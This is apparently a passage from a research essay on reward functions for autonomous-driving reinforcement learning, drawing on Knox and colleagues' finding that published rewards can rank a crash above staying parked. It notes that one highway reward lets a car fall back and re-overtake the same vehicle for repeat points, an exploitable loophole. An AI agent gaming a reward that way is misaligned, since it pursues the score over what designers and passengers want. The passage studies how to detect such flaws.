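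Published rewards can be far from what people want. Seven of the nine that Knox and colleagues could check gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. Under one of these rewards, the car that crashed earned 501 points, mostly for the distance it covered, and the parked car earned 0. The penalty for destroying the car was 0.00002 points. If published rewards can score a crash above staying parked, the absence of a history term is weak evidence that the designer's real goal didn't need one.

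Several of the ten rewards seem to leave out something that depends on the past. The roundabout reward subtracts half the square of the steering angle. The penalty is therefore 0.02 per step whether the agent holds the angle at 0.2 radians or swings it between 0.2 and −0.2 at every step, although passengers would notice the difference. A penalty on the squared change in angle would be 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, but computing it would require the previous angle.

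The highway reward gives 0.5 points for each vehicle overtaken. The published formula allows a car to fall back and overtake the same vehicle again, though slowing down would reduce its reward for speed. To exclude repeats, the reward would need a list of vehicles the car had already passed.

Traffic law can also make a reward depend on history. A car crossing the line at a stop sign at 5 km/h may have stopped a moment earlier or rolled through, and one bit of memory would distinguish the two. None of the ten rewards has a term for stop signs, possibly because the designers' simulators had no stop signs. A realistic version of the same task could need memory that the research version did not.

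These explanations can all be true at once, and the formulas alone can't show which is most important. A test that Knox and colleagues use, which compares how people and a reward function rank two drives, could help. Researchers could choose pairs of drives that begin differently but end with the same step, and ask people to judge that last step. If people judged it differently in the two drives but the reward function gave it the same value, the designer would have left out a part of the goal that depends on history.
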